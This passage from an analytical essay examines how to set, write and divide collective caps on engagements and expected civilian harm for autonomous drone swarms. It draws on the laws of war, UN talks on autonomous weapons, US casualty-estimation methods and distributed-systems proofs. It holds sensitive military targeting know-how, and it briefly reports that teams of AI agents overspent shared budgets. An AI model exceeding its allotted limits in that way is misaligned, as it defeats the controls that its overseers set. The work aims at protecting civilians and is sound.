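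The duty requires effort rather than a particular result, and the authors concede that commanders have wide discretion over what is reasonably possible. Gillard rejects counting strikes together under the rule of proportionality, but she also turns to Article 57, writing that repeated high harm may raise the question of whether the attacker took the required precautions. Since both sides of the dispute accept this argument, a collective limit is easier to defend as a precaution than as a reading of proportionality.

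### When adding up weakens protection

Adding strikes together can also make it easier to justify a bad one. Suppose nine strikes each destroy a rocket launcher with an expected civilian harm of 0.1, and a tenth would hit a half-empty supply lorry beside a clinic with an expected harm of 3. The tenth strike is probably disproportionate on its own. But if all ten are judged together, they destroy nine launchers and a lorry with an expected harm of 3.9, which may look acceptable. An attacker who wants to hit the lorry therefore has a reason to prefer the wider grouping.

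A simplified model shows how general the problem is. Suppose planners could put numbers on the harm h and the advantage a of each strike, and that the harm is excessive when it is more than k times the advantage. If every strike passes its own test, then h₁ ≤ k × a₁, h₂ ≤ k × a₂ and so on. Adding these up gives:

h₁ + h₂ + … ≤ k × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

If harms and advantages simply add, strikes that each pass the test individually also pass it as a total. The only difference that testing the total can make is to allow a strike that would fail on its own.

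A combined test is stricter than separate tests when advantages overlap or harms make each other worse. Advantages overlap when, for example, five drone strikes are each credited with destroying the same vehicle. Harms compound when, for instance, one strike destroys the hospital that would have treated people injured by the next. The Just Security article describes compounding harm in Gaza, where each new displacement falls on people already weakened by hunger and earlier attacks. Its claim that an operation can fail a test that each of its decisions passes therefore holds where harm compounds, but a large number of strikes is not enough to make it hold.

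Combined assessment can also rightly permit more than separate assessment would. A strike on one of six air-defence sites might look pointless if the other five remained, but striking all six would open the route.

Unlike a combined proportionality test, a collective limit on expected civilian harm does not take military advantage into account. Destroying nine rocket launchers does not increase the commander's allowance. The nine strikes use 0.9 of the allowance of 6, leaving 5.1.

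But the strike on the lorry beside the clinic would fit within that 5.1, so a collective limit alone would allow it, while the per-drone threshold of 0.5 would stop it. A swarm could also use its whole allowance on one worthless target without exceeding the limit. A collective limit should therefore be added to the proportionality test and cannot replace it. Before each engagement, the strike should pass the test for its own attack, including any other strikes that belong to that attack, and should fit within what remains of the collective limit.

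Whether a mission stayed within a total of 6 does not show whether it was lawful, because the commander chose that figure. Gillard writes that armed forces often adopt limits stricter than the law, and mentions NATO's "zero civilian casualty allowance" for its air operation over Libya. The daily cap that Israel applied in Gaza was also an order that the military could withdraw, and it soon did.

### UN talks on the scale of autonomous attacks

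In a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), governments have discussed whether to make limits on scale an international standard. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair revised between sessions.

Under the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should make sure that the people responsible for such weapons can anticipate and control their effects. One way is to restrict the scale of an operation, through limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The draft gives no figure, and it uses "should" here, whereas other paragraphs contain outright prohibitions.

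The draft describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components. A restriction on a system's number of engagements is a collective limit if the whole swarm counts as one system, but only a per-drone limit if each drone counts as a separate system.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version, dated 5 June 2026, and a draft final report dated 7 July. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes the versions between May 2025 and 31 August 2026 as similar. The phrase on engagements probably stayed in until the last week of talks. On 1 September, delegates were discussing new suggestions from the chair that left it out, and several asked him to put it back, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

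Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but still wanted that number mentioned explicitly. It considered a limit on engagements before fresh authorisation is required a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. Nigeria called such a limit a concrete and important safeguard. Israel wanted the examples of scale limits removed or heavily qualified. It said that the United States and South Korea shared its view that the measures in the wider list were practical tools for some circumstances, not requirements for all. Canada also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations.

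The delegates also disagreed over when people must exercise judgement, which is central to Pollard's argument. Norway objected to wording that could treat a decision before activation as always sufficient, because constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Israel feared that the same wording would demand a human decision for each use, and said that people could also exercise judgement through measures taken beforehand. Norway's position favours a swarm that its commander can still stop or restrict after launch, while Israel's leaves more room for limits that the commander sets once and the drones then apply.

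The International Committee of the Red Cross's position was close to Norway's. It held that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It considered the reference to engagements useful, concrete guidance and wanted it restored. It regarded the listed measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary and the draft set no thresholds for area or duration. It also asked for a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house, by contrast, is a military target only when soldiers are using it or have some other military purpose for it.

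The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria later complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These public statements do not show whether the number of engagements returned to the text. A legal adviser who wants to cite the report to support a cap should first check the list of measures, which appears to have been in paragraph 36 by the last day.

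Some swarms may fall outside the report's description of autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished on the last day between a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. A swarm that looks for any tank in an area clearly fits the description, but one ordered to attack a particular tank company may not, even though it could cause the same total harm. Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations.

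The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers had blocked a stronger mandate. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. Before the conference, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the draft. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

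Any binding international rule on the number of engagements is therefore at least two years away, and until then national rules matter more. The main American one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version, which later amendments may have changed, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other operational constraints that they intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. That version sets no maximum number of engagements, but a commander could impose one as an operational constraint.

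## Writing the limit as a number

A commander who caps a swarm's engagements has to write the cap into the order before launch. A limit such as "at most 16" is usable only if the order also states what to count, where and for how long, which drones the limit covers, and at what moment a strike counts against it. A careless definition can double the force allowed under the same number.

### Munitions, engagements, explosive weight or harm

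The last column of the table concerns a drone's own strikes. Adding them up across the swarm is a separate problem.

| Quantity | What a cap on it prevents | What it misses | Can a drone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | The swarm using everything it carries | Where the munitions land and how powerful they are | Yes, from its own racks |
| Engagements | Long runs of wrong strikes, whatever the cause | The size of each strike and who is nearby | Yes, if its software logs each decision to strike |
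| Explosive weight | Heavy bombardment in total | Place, fuze and surroundings | Yes, from a load list that the crew enters before take-off |
| Expected civilian harm | Harm building up over many strikes | Misidentified targets and anything the estimate leaves out | No, it can only estimate |

Munitions are the easiest to count, but their number is a poor measure of harm. A small charge that hits a lone vehicle in a field may endanger nobody, while the same charge in a crowded market could kill many people. A count of engagements has the same weakness. It differs from a count of munitions because one engagement can use several, as when a drone drops two on one target in a single pass. Explosive weight is useful when a swarm carries both small and large warheads, but it doesn't account for the people nearby either.

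Expected civilian harm is closest to what the commander wants to limit, but a drone can only look up or calculate an estimate of it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the published American manual for such estimates, most incidents of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) result from misidentified targets. A harm limit offers little protection against such errors, so the order also needs an engagement limit.

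### Area, period and the drones covered

A limit for a whole city allows all sixteen engagements to fall on one street. A limit of three engagements per small circle, with no overall total, would allow a swarm with enough munitions to make 300 in an hour by spreading them over a hundred separate circles. The twenty-drone example therefore has both a mission total and a density limit. The order should also count each strike at the place where the munition is due to land, because a drone can release it from outside the boundary.

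The period the limit covers needs similar care. A daily limit of sixteen engagements that resets at midnight allows sixteen at 23:50 and another sixteen at 00:10. A limit per mission avoids this, but if landing to rearm ends the mission, the swarm gets a new allowance each time it reloads. It is safer to end the period only when the commander has examined the results and issued a new order.

The order should list the drones by tail number. Otherwise an officer could split the twenty drones into two swarms of ten and allow each swarm 16 engagements, or 32 in all. A replacement for a lost drone should come under the same limit without raising it. The order should specify whether the density limit covers artillery and other swarms in the same district.

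### The moment a strike counts

A strike could count towards the limit when someone authorises it, when the drone releases the munition, or when someone confirms the effect. Confirmation is the worst choice because the total then leaves out munitions still on their way. Suppose the swarm has made 14 of the 16 engagements it is allowed, and five drones request a strike within the same minute. The total stays at 14 until the first effect is confirmed, so all five may go ahead and the swarm ends at 19. Under jamming, some confirmations never arrive, so those strikes are never counted.

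Counting at release leaves a smaller gap, since all five drones could still receive permission before the first one fires. Counting at authorisation closes the gap, but cancelled strikes would use up the allowance too. The order can solve this by treating each authorisation as a reservation. A drone gives its reservation back by reporting that it has abandoned the attack and still carries the munition. If the drone stops reporting, its engagement becomes an unresolved strike, meaning one with an unknown outcome, and the reservation stands.

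Later findings should be able to raise the running total of harm but not lower it. If a strike with an estimate of 0.3 turns out to have injured four people, the commander should replace the 0.3 with 4. But if the commander also subtracted the estimate for every strike that hurt nobody, the swarm could keep striking for as long as nobody was hurt. In the twenty-drone example, it could then make all sixteen strikes at 0.5 each, with a total expected harm of 8.

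### How American analysts estimate harm

Under the 2015 manual, analysts work through up to five levels. On the first four, the analyst draws a zone around the target and checks it for civilian buildings and other protected objects. If the zone contains none, the rating is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If it contains one, the analyst moves to the next level, which shrinks the zone by narrowing the choice of weapon. Level 1 covers almost any conventional weapon, level 2 guided weapons, and level 3 a particular warhead. On level 4, the warhead normally has to explode underground or inside the target.

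A strike with a low rating still carries some risk. On the first three levels, the zone ends where a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Sixteen strikes with a low rating, each with one person standing just outside the zone, could therefore be expected to cause up to 1.6 serious wounds in total. A running total that counts each of these strikes as zero would leave out those expected wounds.

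Only level 5 produces a number of casualties, which includes the injured. For each affected building or outdoor site, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

Tables give the number of people for each type of building by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to become casualties. It is 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the danger radius and 1 for everyone else within the radius.

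Suppose a two-storey house measures 50 by 30 feet, so it has 3,000 square feet of floor, and a quarter of that, 750 square feet, lies in the outer part of the zone. With an invented density of four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 0.75 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.75. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the affected sites around the target and rounds the total up. If this house is the only affected site, the result is 1.

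The analyst then compares the total with a cutoff for that target. If the total exceeds the cutoff at every time of day, the attack needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, US doctrine dropped this cutoff in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the newspaper that such a number is critical because it forces people to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Her argument applies equally to a collective limit.

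The manual's method adds up the estimated harm around each target but does not total it across targets. A facility with several aimpoints gets the highest rating among them, not a sum. Once a target's casualty estimate has been compared with the cutoff, no step adds it to the estimate for the next target. With a cutoff of one casualty, forty targets could therefore reach a combined estimate of forty without any of them needing higher approval.

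Adding up the manual's final figures would also distort a collective limit, because they are rounded up. Twelve strikes at 0.5 each total 6, but rounding each one up first gives 12. The running total should therefore use the unrounded figures. These still tend to be higher than true averages, because the population tables use standard maximum densities.

The 2015 text shows how the method works, but current practice may differ. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and Defense Daily has described an edition between the two as classified. CICDE (2014), the French military's joint doctrine centre, also published such a method, as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

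### Estimates for a drone in flight

The American course takes five days and about forty hours of work. When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground may make a quick estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a degraded mode with more risk. A drone that picks its target in flight is similarly short of time. Before launch, staff could prepare a harm map with an estimate for each building and stretch of road, by weapon and time of day, so that the drone would only have to look up the figure.

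Such a map goes out of date. The manual describes estimates as "perishable" and normally requires imagery no more than 90 days old. But in a city under attack, a school can fill with displaced families overnight, so the order should set an expiry time for the map.

### What the estimate leaves out

The American method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from an ammunition store, and people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Leaving out these people is a serious gap for a swarm that hunts lorries, because most of the civilians at risk may be on the road. The manual also exempts aircraft guns and direct-fire rockets of up to 105 mm from the estimate. An order for drones with small munitions should therefore state that every strike needs one.

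The casualty formula covers only some delayed harm. Analysts add casualties from floods, toxic clouds and contaminated air, water or soil, but the formula has no term for people who fall ill because an attack has cut the electricity to a water pump. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers many such effects foreseeable, and its *War in cities* (2017) gives disrupted health care and water distribution as examples. In a later submission, the ICRC (2020) expressed significant doubt that armed forces take enough account of these effects, and warned that some attacks they judge proportionate might not be if they did. Gillard calls for methods that give planners all the necessary information on expected harm.

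Even accurate estimates for single strikes can miss harm that a swarm's strikes cause together. Suppose two power lines supply a hospital, and either one is enough. Cutting one line leaves the hospital running, so each strike has an expected delayed harm of zero. If two drones cut both lines, the hospital loses power, but the two estimates still add up to zero. The simplest protection is to list such installations in the order and forbid strikes near them. Where one is a lawful and important target, a person should assess all the planned strikes on the network together.

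### How errors add up

Suppose a swarm makes twelve strikes, each with an estimated expected harm of 0.5, for a recorded total of 6. If every estimate is 30% too low, the true expected harm of each strike is 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.714, and the true total is about 8.6. Making more strikes does not average the error out, because every estimate is too low. An old population map could cause a shared error like this, as could a crude model based on phone use, such as the one in Gaza that Reuters described.

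Independent errors partly cancel. If each true figure is equally likely to be 0.214 above or below the estimate, the typical error in the total (its standard deviation) is 0.214 × √12, or about 0.74. With the shared error it was about 2.6. For n strikes with a typical error of s each, the general formula is:

typical error of the total = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.5 the typical error is 1.9, which is closer to the shared case than to the independent one.

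Whether the errors cancel also depends on which strikes go ahead. Suppose every possible strike has a true expected harm of 0.6, and its estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The errors are independent and average zero. But the threshold of 0.5 blocks every strike estimated at 0.8, so every strike that goes ahead has an estimate of 0.4, which is too low. Twelve of them have a recorded total of 4.8 and a true total of 7.2.

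If investigators regularly compare estimates with results, staff can correct a consistent bias. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the American method wherever it systematically underestimates casualties. To correct the 30% error, staff would divide each estimate by 0.7 before using it. A strike at 0.5 would then count as 0.71 and fail the per-drone rule. The correction is accurate only if the investigations are, and these are difficult when a swarm strikes out of contact and nobody can visit the site.

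Even perfect estimates do not cap the actual number of casualties. Suppose each of the twelve strikes has an even chance of causing one casualty or none. The expected total is six, but the chance of more than six casualties is 39%. To bring that chance below 5%, the swarm would have to stop after eight strikes, at an expected total of four. Now suppose each of the twelve strikes instead has a 5% chance of causing ten casualties and otherwise causes none. The expected total is still six, but the chance of at least ten casualties is 46%.

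### Hard limits and average limits

A hard limit applies to every mission, while an average limit applies only to the average over many missions. Nine missions without casualties and one with 50 would satisfy an average limit of 6 casualties per mission, because the average is 5. If an order doesn't specify which kind of limit it sets, the limit could be read as an average.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) presents CONCORD, a framework for software that plans air strikes by crewed aircraft. It distinguishes three meanings of a constraint. The first is a limit that the planner can check before take-off, such as a ban on crossing closed airspace. The other two apply to chance events, such as losing an aircraft, where the planner can only cap how often a mission breaks the limit. The second meaning caps the average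 over all scenarios, and the third caps each scenario separately.

For example, a planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and is allowed to break a limit in at most 5% of missions.

| Option | Reward | Missions that break a limit in A | Missions that break a limit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Put off the decision | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

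If the 5% applies to the average, the best choice is the cautious plan in both situations. The reward is 0.8 and the average rate is exactly 5%, but all the violations happen in B, at twice the permitted rate. If the 5% applies to the plan chosen in each situation, the planner has to delay the decision in B, and the average reward falls to 0.55. If the planner chose the cautious plan half the time in B and delayed the other half, the rate there would fall to 5%, with an average reward of 0.675. But the risk would still be 10% whenever it chose the cautious plan in B.

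Bagci and colleagues then trained seven kinds of planning software in a commercial wargame simulator. Each learned from 8,000 simulated missions in five scenarios, and the researchers repeated the training three times. A mission broke the limits if it lost a crewed aircraft, brought one back with too little fuel or entered closed airspace. The researchers tested every trained planner on 200 new missions per scenario.

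When trained without limits, the software broke a limit in 44% of the test missions. Planners trained against an average limit did much better overall, but could still break limits often in one scenario. One planner broke a limit in 3.9% of its missions, within the permitted 5%, but all of these violations were in a single scenario, where the rate was 19.5%. Another averaged 3.4%, with a rate of 17% in its worst scenario.

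The researchers' method, HardNet-PPO, may choose only plans that pass a check by a learned risk model. When it recommended its best plan, it broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 test missions, and the measured rate of violations was at most 5% in every scenario and training run. It earned about the same reward as the best planner with an average limit. But it was safe partly because it sometimes did not attack. In two of the scenarios, it stood down in four of six cases. In another case, the package attacked and destroyed nothing. Software without limits had found a safe and effective plan in three of the same six cases. A swarm's record of keeping its limit should therefore appear beside its record of completing missions.

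The distinction also applies to a swarm's limits on civilian harm, although the study did not test such limits and its planners made one decision per mission, whereas a swarm makes many. Limits on a count of engagements or a sum of estimates can be hard limits, because a swarm that knows the running total can check it before each strike. Actual casualties depend partly on chance, so a commander can only set a maximum probability of exceeding a casualty limit. That probability should apply separately to each type of mission, such as daytime missions in a city. Otherwise, safe missions over open country can keep the overall probability low even if another type of mission is dangerous.

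### A complete limit for the twenty drones

The written limit below uses the numbers from the twenty-drone example. The expiry time and the distance from protected sites are also invented.

- **Drones covered.** The limit covers the twenty drones on the attached list and any drone that joins or replaces them. New drones do not raise it.
- **Area.** The swarm may strike only inside the marked mission area. The planned point of impact determines where a strike counts.
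- **Period.** The limit runs from the first take-off until the commander has reviewed the results and signed a new order. Landing to rearm does not reset it.
- **Hard limits.** The swarm may make at most 16 engagements, with a total expected civilian harm of at most 6. It may make at most 3 engagements within any circle of 500-metre radius in any hour.
- **Per-drone rule.** No strike may have an expected civilian harm above 0.5.
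- **Estimates.** Each drone takes its estimate from the mission's harm map, after correction for known bias and without rounding. The map expires after 12 hours. Without a valid estimate, the drone may not strike.
- **Protected sites.** No drone may strike within 200 metres of a listed hospital, water plant or power installation.
- **Counting.** Each authorisation reserves one engagement and its estimated harm. The reservation ends only if the drone reports that it has abandoned the attack and still carries the munition. Later findings may raise the recorded harm but not lower it.
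- **Changes.** Only the commander who signed the order may raise a limit, in writing and by a stated amount.

Suppose the swarm has made ten strikes with a total expected harm of 4.6, and two more drones have permission for strikes at 0.5 each. The running total is then 12 engagements and 5.6 in expected harm. That leaves four engagements but only 0.4 of the harm allowance, so another drone may not make a strike at 0.5, even though the strike passes the per-drone rule. If one of the two drones then reports that it has abandoned its attack and still has its munition, the total falls to 11 engagements and 5.1, and the new strike can go ahead. If that drone stops communicating instead, the new strike has to wait.

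## Deciding whether a limit can be divided among drones

A running total works only while the drones can report to whoever keeps it. A jammed drone has little information beyond a record of its own strikes, so a commander who expects jamming would like to replace the collective limit with rules that each drone can check alone. This is possible when the limit applies to a sum, but the drawback grows with the number of drones. It is often impossible when one strike can worsen the harm from another.

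### What independent checks cannot protect

A recent proof seems to rule out dividing a limit among drones. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that AI agents sharing a budget of tool calls or money cannot be sure of staying within it if each agent checks only its own spending. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, but together they spend 12. The result holds for any team of two or more agents and any budget of at least 1. In Heng's experiments, teams of AI agents usually overspent even when they could see the running count.

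The argument carries over to drones. Suppose the twenty-drone swarm has made 15 of its 16 engagements when a jammer splits it in two. Each side still has a count of 15, so each side makes one more strike and the swarm ends at 17. More generally, if the swarm has used u of a limit L when it breaks into g groups, each group may still use L − u. As long as the drones have munitions left:

largest possible overshoot = (g − 1) × (L − u)

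An early split can therefore cause a larger overshoot than a late one. Two groups could overshoot by 10 if they lose contact after six engagements, but by only 1 if they lose contact after fifteen. But if all twenty drones lose contact with each other after fifteen engagements, the overshoot could reach 19.

But Heng's result covers only agents that each compare their own spending with the whole budget. Heng gives two possible fixes, a central record that refuses any spending above the total or fixed quotas that add up to the budget. A quota is a per-drone rule, so the proof leaves open whether a commander can turn a collective limit into a set of such rules.

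### The database test behind the proof

Heng's argument rests on an older idea, invariant confluence, from *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* by Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014). They wanted to know when database servers can accept changes without communicating with each other. An invariant is a rule that the data must always satisfy, for example that no account balance is negative. Suppose two servers start with the same valid record, and each independently accepts changes that keep its own copy within the rule. The servers then merge their copies, keeping all the changes. If the merged record satisfies the rule in every such case, the rule and the permitted changes are invariant confluent.

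Bailis and colleagues proved that servers can safely accept every change their own copy allows, without coordinating, if and only if this property holds. If it holds, each server can check its own changes, because no merge will break the rule. If it fails, there are two sets of changes that are each acceptable alone but break the rule together. When a network split puts one set on each side, each server accepts its own set because it can't detect the other.

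*Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) gives an example based on Denmark's electronic prescription system. A patient has a prescription for one box of aspirin. He and an accomplice present it at two pharmacies at the same moment. Both pharmacies' records show one box left on the prescription, so each pharmacy hands one over.

When a rule sets a maximum for a count, servers can safely lower the count on their own but cannot safely raise it. A swarm's count of engagements only rises, so a limit on total engagements fails the test. A ban on strikes inside a marked zone passes, because merging two records that contain no strike in the zone gives a record that also contains none. The per-drone threshold of 0.5 passes for the same reason. Bailis and colleagues also examined the twelve rules in a standard benchmark for order-processing databases. Ten passed, and the two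 that failed both required order numbers to run in an unbroken sequence, which means keeping a shared count.

Drones differ from databases in two important ways. A shop that sells the same item twice can refund one customer, but nobody can take back a strike, so merging the drones' records after a split can only reveal an overshoot. The second difference helps the commander, because the theorem assumes that a server accepts every change its own copy allows, whereas a drone can refuse a strike that would have fitted within the limit, and fixed shares rely on such refusals.

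### Why fixed shares work, and why nothing looser does

Suppose n drones cannot communicate after launch and the swarm must keep a sum, such as its number of engagements, within L. Let m₁, m₂, …, mₙ be the most that each drone's instructions ever allow it to use, and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ what the drones actually use. If the maxima add up to no more than L, the limit always holds:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ ≤ L

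Suppose the maxima add up to more than L. Each drone decides from its own observations, so no drone holds back because another has struck. In some mission, every drone may find enough targets to use its maximum, and the total, m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ, will then exceed L. A hard limit has to hold in that mission too, so the maxima must add up to no more than L. Any rule that guarantees a hard limit on a sum without communication must therefore give each drone a fixed share, however sophisticated the drones' software is.

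The second half of the proof assumes that all the drones could find enough targets in the same mission. If a district contains only ten vehicles and the drones may strike nothing else, larger maxima may be safe, but the limit then depends on the intelligence being right. The proof also does not apply to drones that can see each other's strikes, because they are in effect communicating.

The shares need not be equal. *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm* (2024), a paper on control engineering, rewrites one shared constraint as a separate constraint for each agent by including adjustments that add up to zero. In the twenty-drone example, an equal share of the harm limit is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. The commander could raise the share of twelve drones by 0.2 each and lower that of the other eight by 0.3 each. The increases and decreases both total 2.4, so the shares still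 add up to 6. Changing the shares during the mission would require messages.

A limit can also be divided through a chain of command. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that when software agents delegate work to other agents, total spending stays within the top budget if each agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out never exceed its own budget. In a swarm, the commander could give four squad leaders four engagements each. A leader that keeps one for itself would have three to hand out. Staff can check such a plan before take-off by adding up the shares at each level.

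Dividing a limit among drones assumes that each share has one holder and that the holder counts correctly. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that allocations alone do not keep the total within budget when replies are lost or actions finish late. If a commander gives a silent drone's share to another drone and both then strike, the swarm has used the same share twice.

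### What division costs

With equal shares of 0.3, no drone in the example may make a strike with an expected civilian harm of 0.5, although twelve such strikes would fit within the limit of 6. Equal shares keep the swarm within the limit, but they rule out these strikes even when a mission calls for only one such strike.

The adjusted shares allow all twelve strikes, but only if the drones that have shares find the targets. Suppose two different drones, chosen at random, find two targets at 0.5. The chance that both drones have a share is 12/20 × 11/19, or about 35%. The chance that neither has one is 8/20 × 7/19, or about 15%. With a reliable shared count, the swarm could strike both targets whichever drones found them.

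Dividing a limit on total use into fixed shares unavoidably rules out some combinations that the limit permits. According to *Decomposition During Search for Propagation-Based Constraint Solvers* (2007), a constraint splits into independent parts only if its permitted combinations form a product. For two drones, a product is a rectangle on a graph with one drone's use on each axis. If their total use is limited to 6, the permitted combinations form a triangle with an area of 18. Equal shares of 3 keep a square with an area of 9, half of the triangle. Unequal shares keep less, such as an area of 8 for shares of 2 and 4.

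For n drones, the permitted combinations have a volume of Lⁿ/n!, and equal shares keep (L/n)ⁿ of it. The fraction kept is therefore:

n! ÷ nⁿ

For twenty drones this is about 2 in 100 million. This figure treats every way of spreading the harm as equally likely, so it is not a forecast of how many missions would fail. Equal shares would cause no loss if every drone needed about 0.2. The loss is greatest when a few drones find most of the targets.

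Dividing the limit among groups that stay in contact has much smaller drawbacks than dividing it among single drones. The table shows the result of splitting the limit of 6 equally.

| Groups | Share of each group | Strikes at 0.5 per group | Strikes at 0.5 in total | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 12 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 10 | 3.8% |
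| 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002% |

Four groups of five drones could still make all twelve strikes. Five groups would each have 0.2 left over, too little for a strike at 0.5. If jamming breaks up a group, its members face the original problem on a smaller scale, so planners should form groups around the radio links most likely to survive.

Vora, Shomorony and Ornik (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs*, divided a repair budget among groups of factory robots that wear out, in proportion to each group's size. Their planner also mixed robots likely to fail early with robots likely to last, so that the groups would need similar numbers of repairs. In simulations with 100 robots, the first failure came after 81 steps on average, against 38 with random groups. This supports matching shares to expected demand, but it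 is weak evidence about scarcity, because the planner used about 29 of the 1,000 repairs it was allowed and a swarm may well reach its limit. A central planner also directed all the repairs, and a swarm under jamming would not have one.

### Harm that does not add up

Shares limit the sum of the harms estimated for each strike, so they protect civilians only if the harms from separate strikes can simply be added. In the earlier example of a hospital with two power lines, suppose that losing either line causes an expected civilian harm of 0.1 and losing both causes 5. Two drones that each cut one line pass the per-drone threshold of 0.5 and record a total of 0.2. If the swarm then uses the remaining 5.8 of its allowance of 6 elsewhere, the true expected harm is 10.8.

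No rule that depends only on a single strike can allow a strike on either line but forbid striking both. If one drone's rule lets it cut the first line and another drone's rule lets it cut the second, the two drones may cut both lines in the same mission. Bailis and colleagues give a similar example from databases, in which at least one user must always remain. If two servers each delete a different one of the last two users, both follow the rule, but no users remain when their records are merged.

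The extra harm of 4.8 comes from combining the two strikes, so it cannot be assigned to either one. A more accurate estimate for each line would not help, because 0.1 is the correct figure for either strike alone.

Two strikes can also do less expected harm together than the sum of their separate estimates. Suppose one civilian is inside a building and each strike has a 40% chance of killing that person. The estimates add up to 0.8, but if the strikes are independent, the chance of a death is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The running total is then 0.16 too high, which wastes some of the swarm's allowance but doesn't let it exceed the limit. If people run in to help after the first strike, however, the sum can be too low.

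### Remedies for linked targets

The simplest way to protect the hospital's power supply is to name one power line that no drone may strike. This removes one target and requires no messages. The twenty-drone order already forbids strikes within 200 metres of a listed hospital or power installation, but a power line may run for many kilometres beyond that distance, so the protected line must also be listed.

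If the commander wants to keep both options open, one drone or command post can decide about both lines. It may permit either strike, as long as it counts a line as cut whenever the outcome of a strike is unknown. But if the drone in charge crashes, the others may have to leave both lines alone.

Staff can also list forbidden combinations of strikes. Under jamming, a drone cannot check whether another has already struck the other line, so the list must also specify who may strike when the links fail. A list of pairs may be incomplete. If three lines supply the hospital and any one is enough, any two strikes leave it with power and only the third causes a blackout. Heng proved more generally that, whatever size of group a checker examines, some sets of rules pass every check of that size and still conflict as a whole. The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size, from 435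 pairs among thirty sites to 4,060 groups of three. It is easier to state what must keep working, for example that the hospital must keep at least one of its lines.

For a worst-case estimate, staff give each strike a score, chosen so that the scores for any combination of strikes add up to at least the combination's true expected harm. A limit on the total score then also limits the expected harm, and the commander can divide it into shares. For the two lines, each score must be at least 0.1 and the two together at least 5. Scores of 2.5 each would meet this condition, but a single strike would then use 2.5 of the allowance for a true expected harm of 0.1. If the threshold of 0.5 also applies to scores, the drones may strike neither line. With scores of 4.9 and 0.1, they could strike only the second line, which has the same effect as protecting the first.

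All these remedies depend on staff knowing how the targets are connected. Bailis and colleagues warn that their test protects only the rules that someone has written down. If nobody knows that a clinic gets its water from a pump on one of the lines, no division of the limit will account for that.

### Learning to divide responsibility

Software can also learn in simulation how a team should keep within a shared limit. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) trains small teams of simulated robots, each acting on its own observations. In one task, three robots push a package around obstacles without letting it come too close to any obstacle. Penalising all three equally for a breach can deadlock them, because only one may need to change direction.

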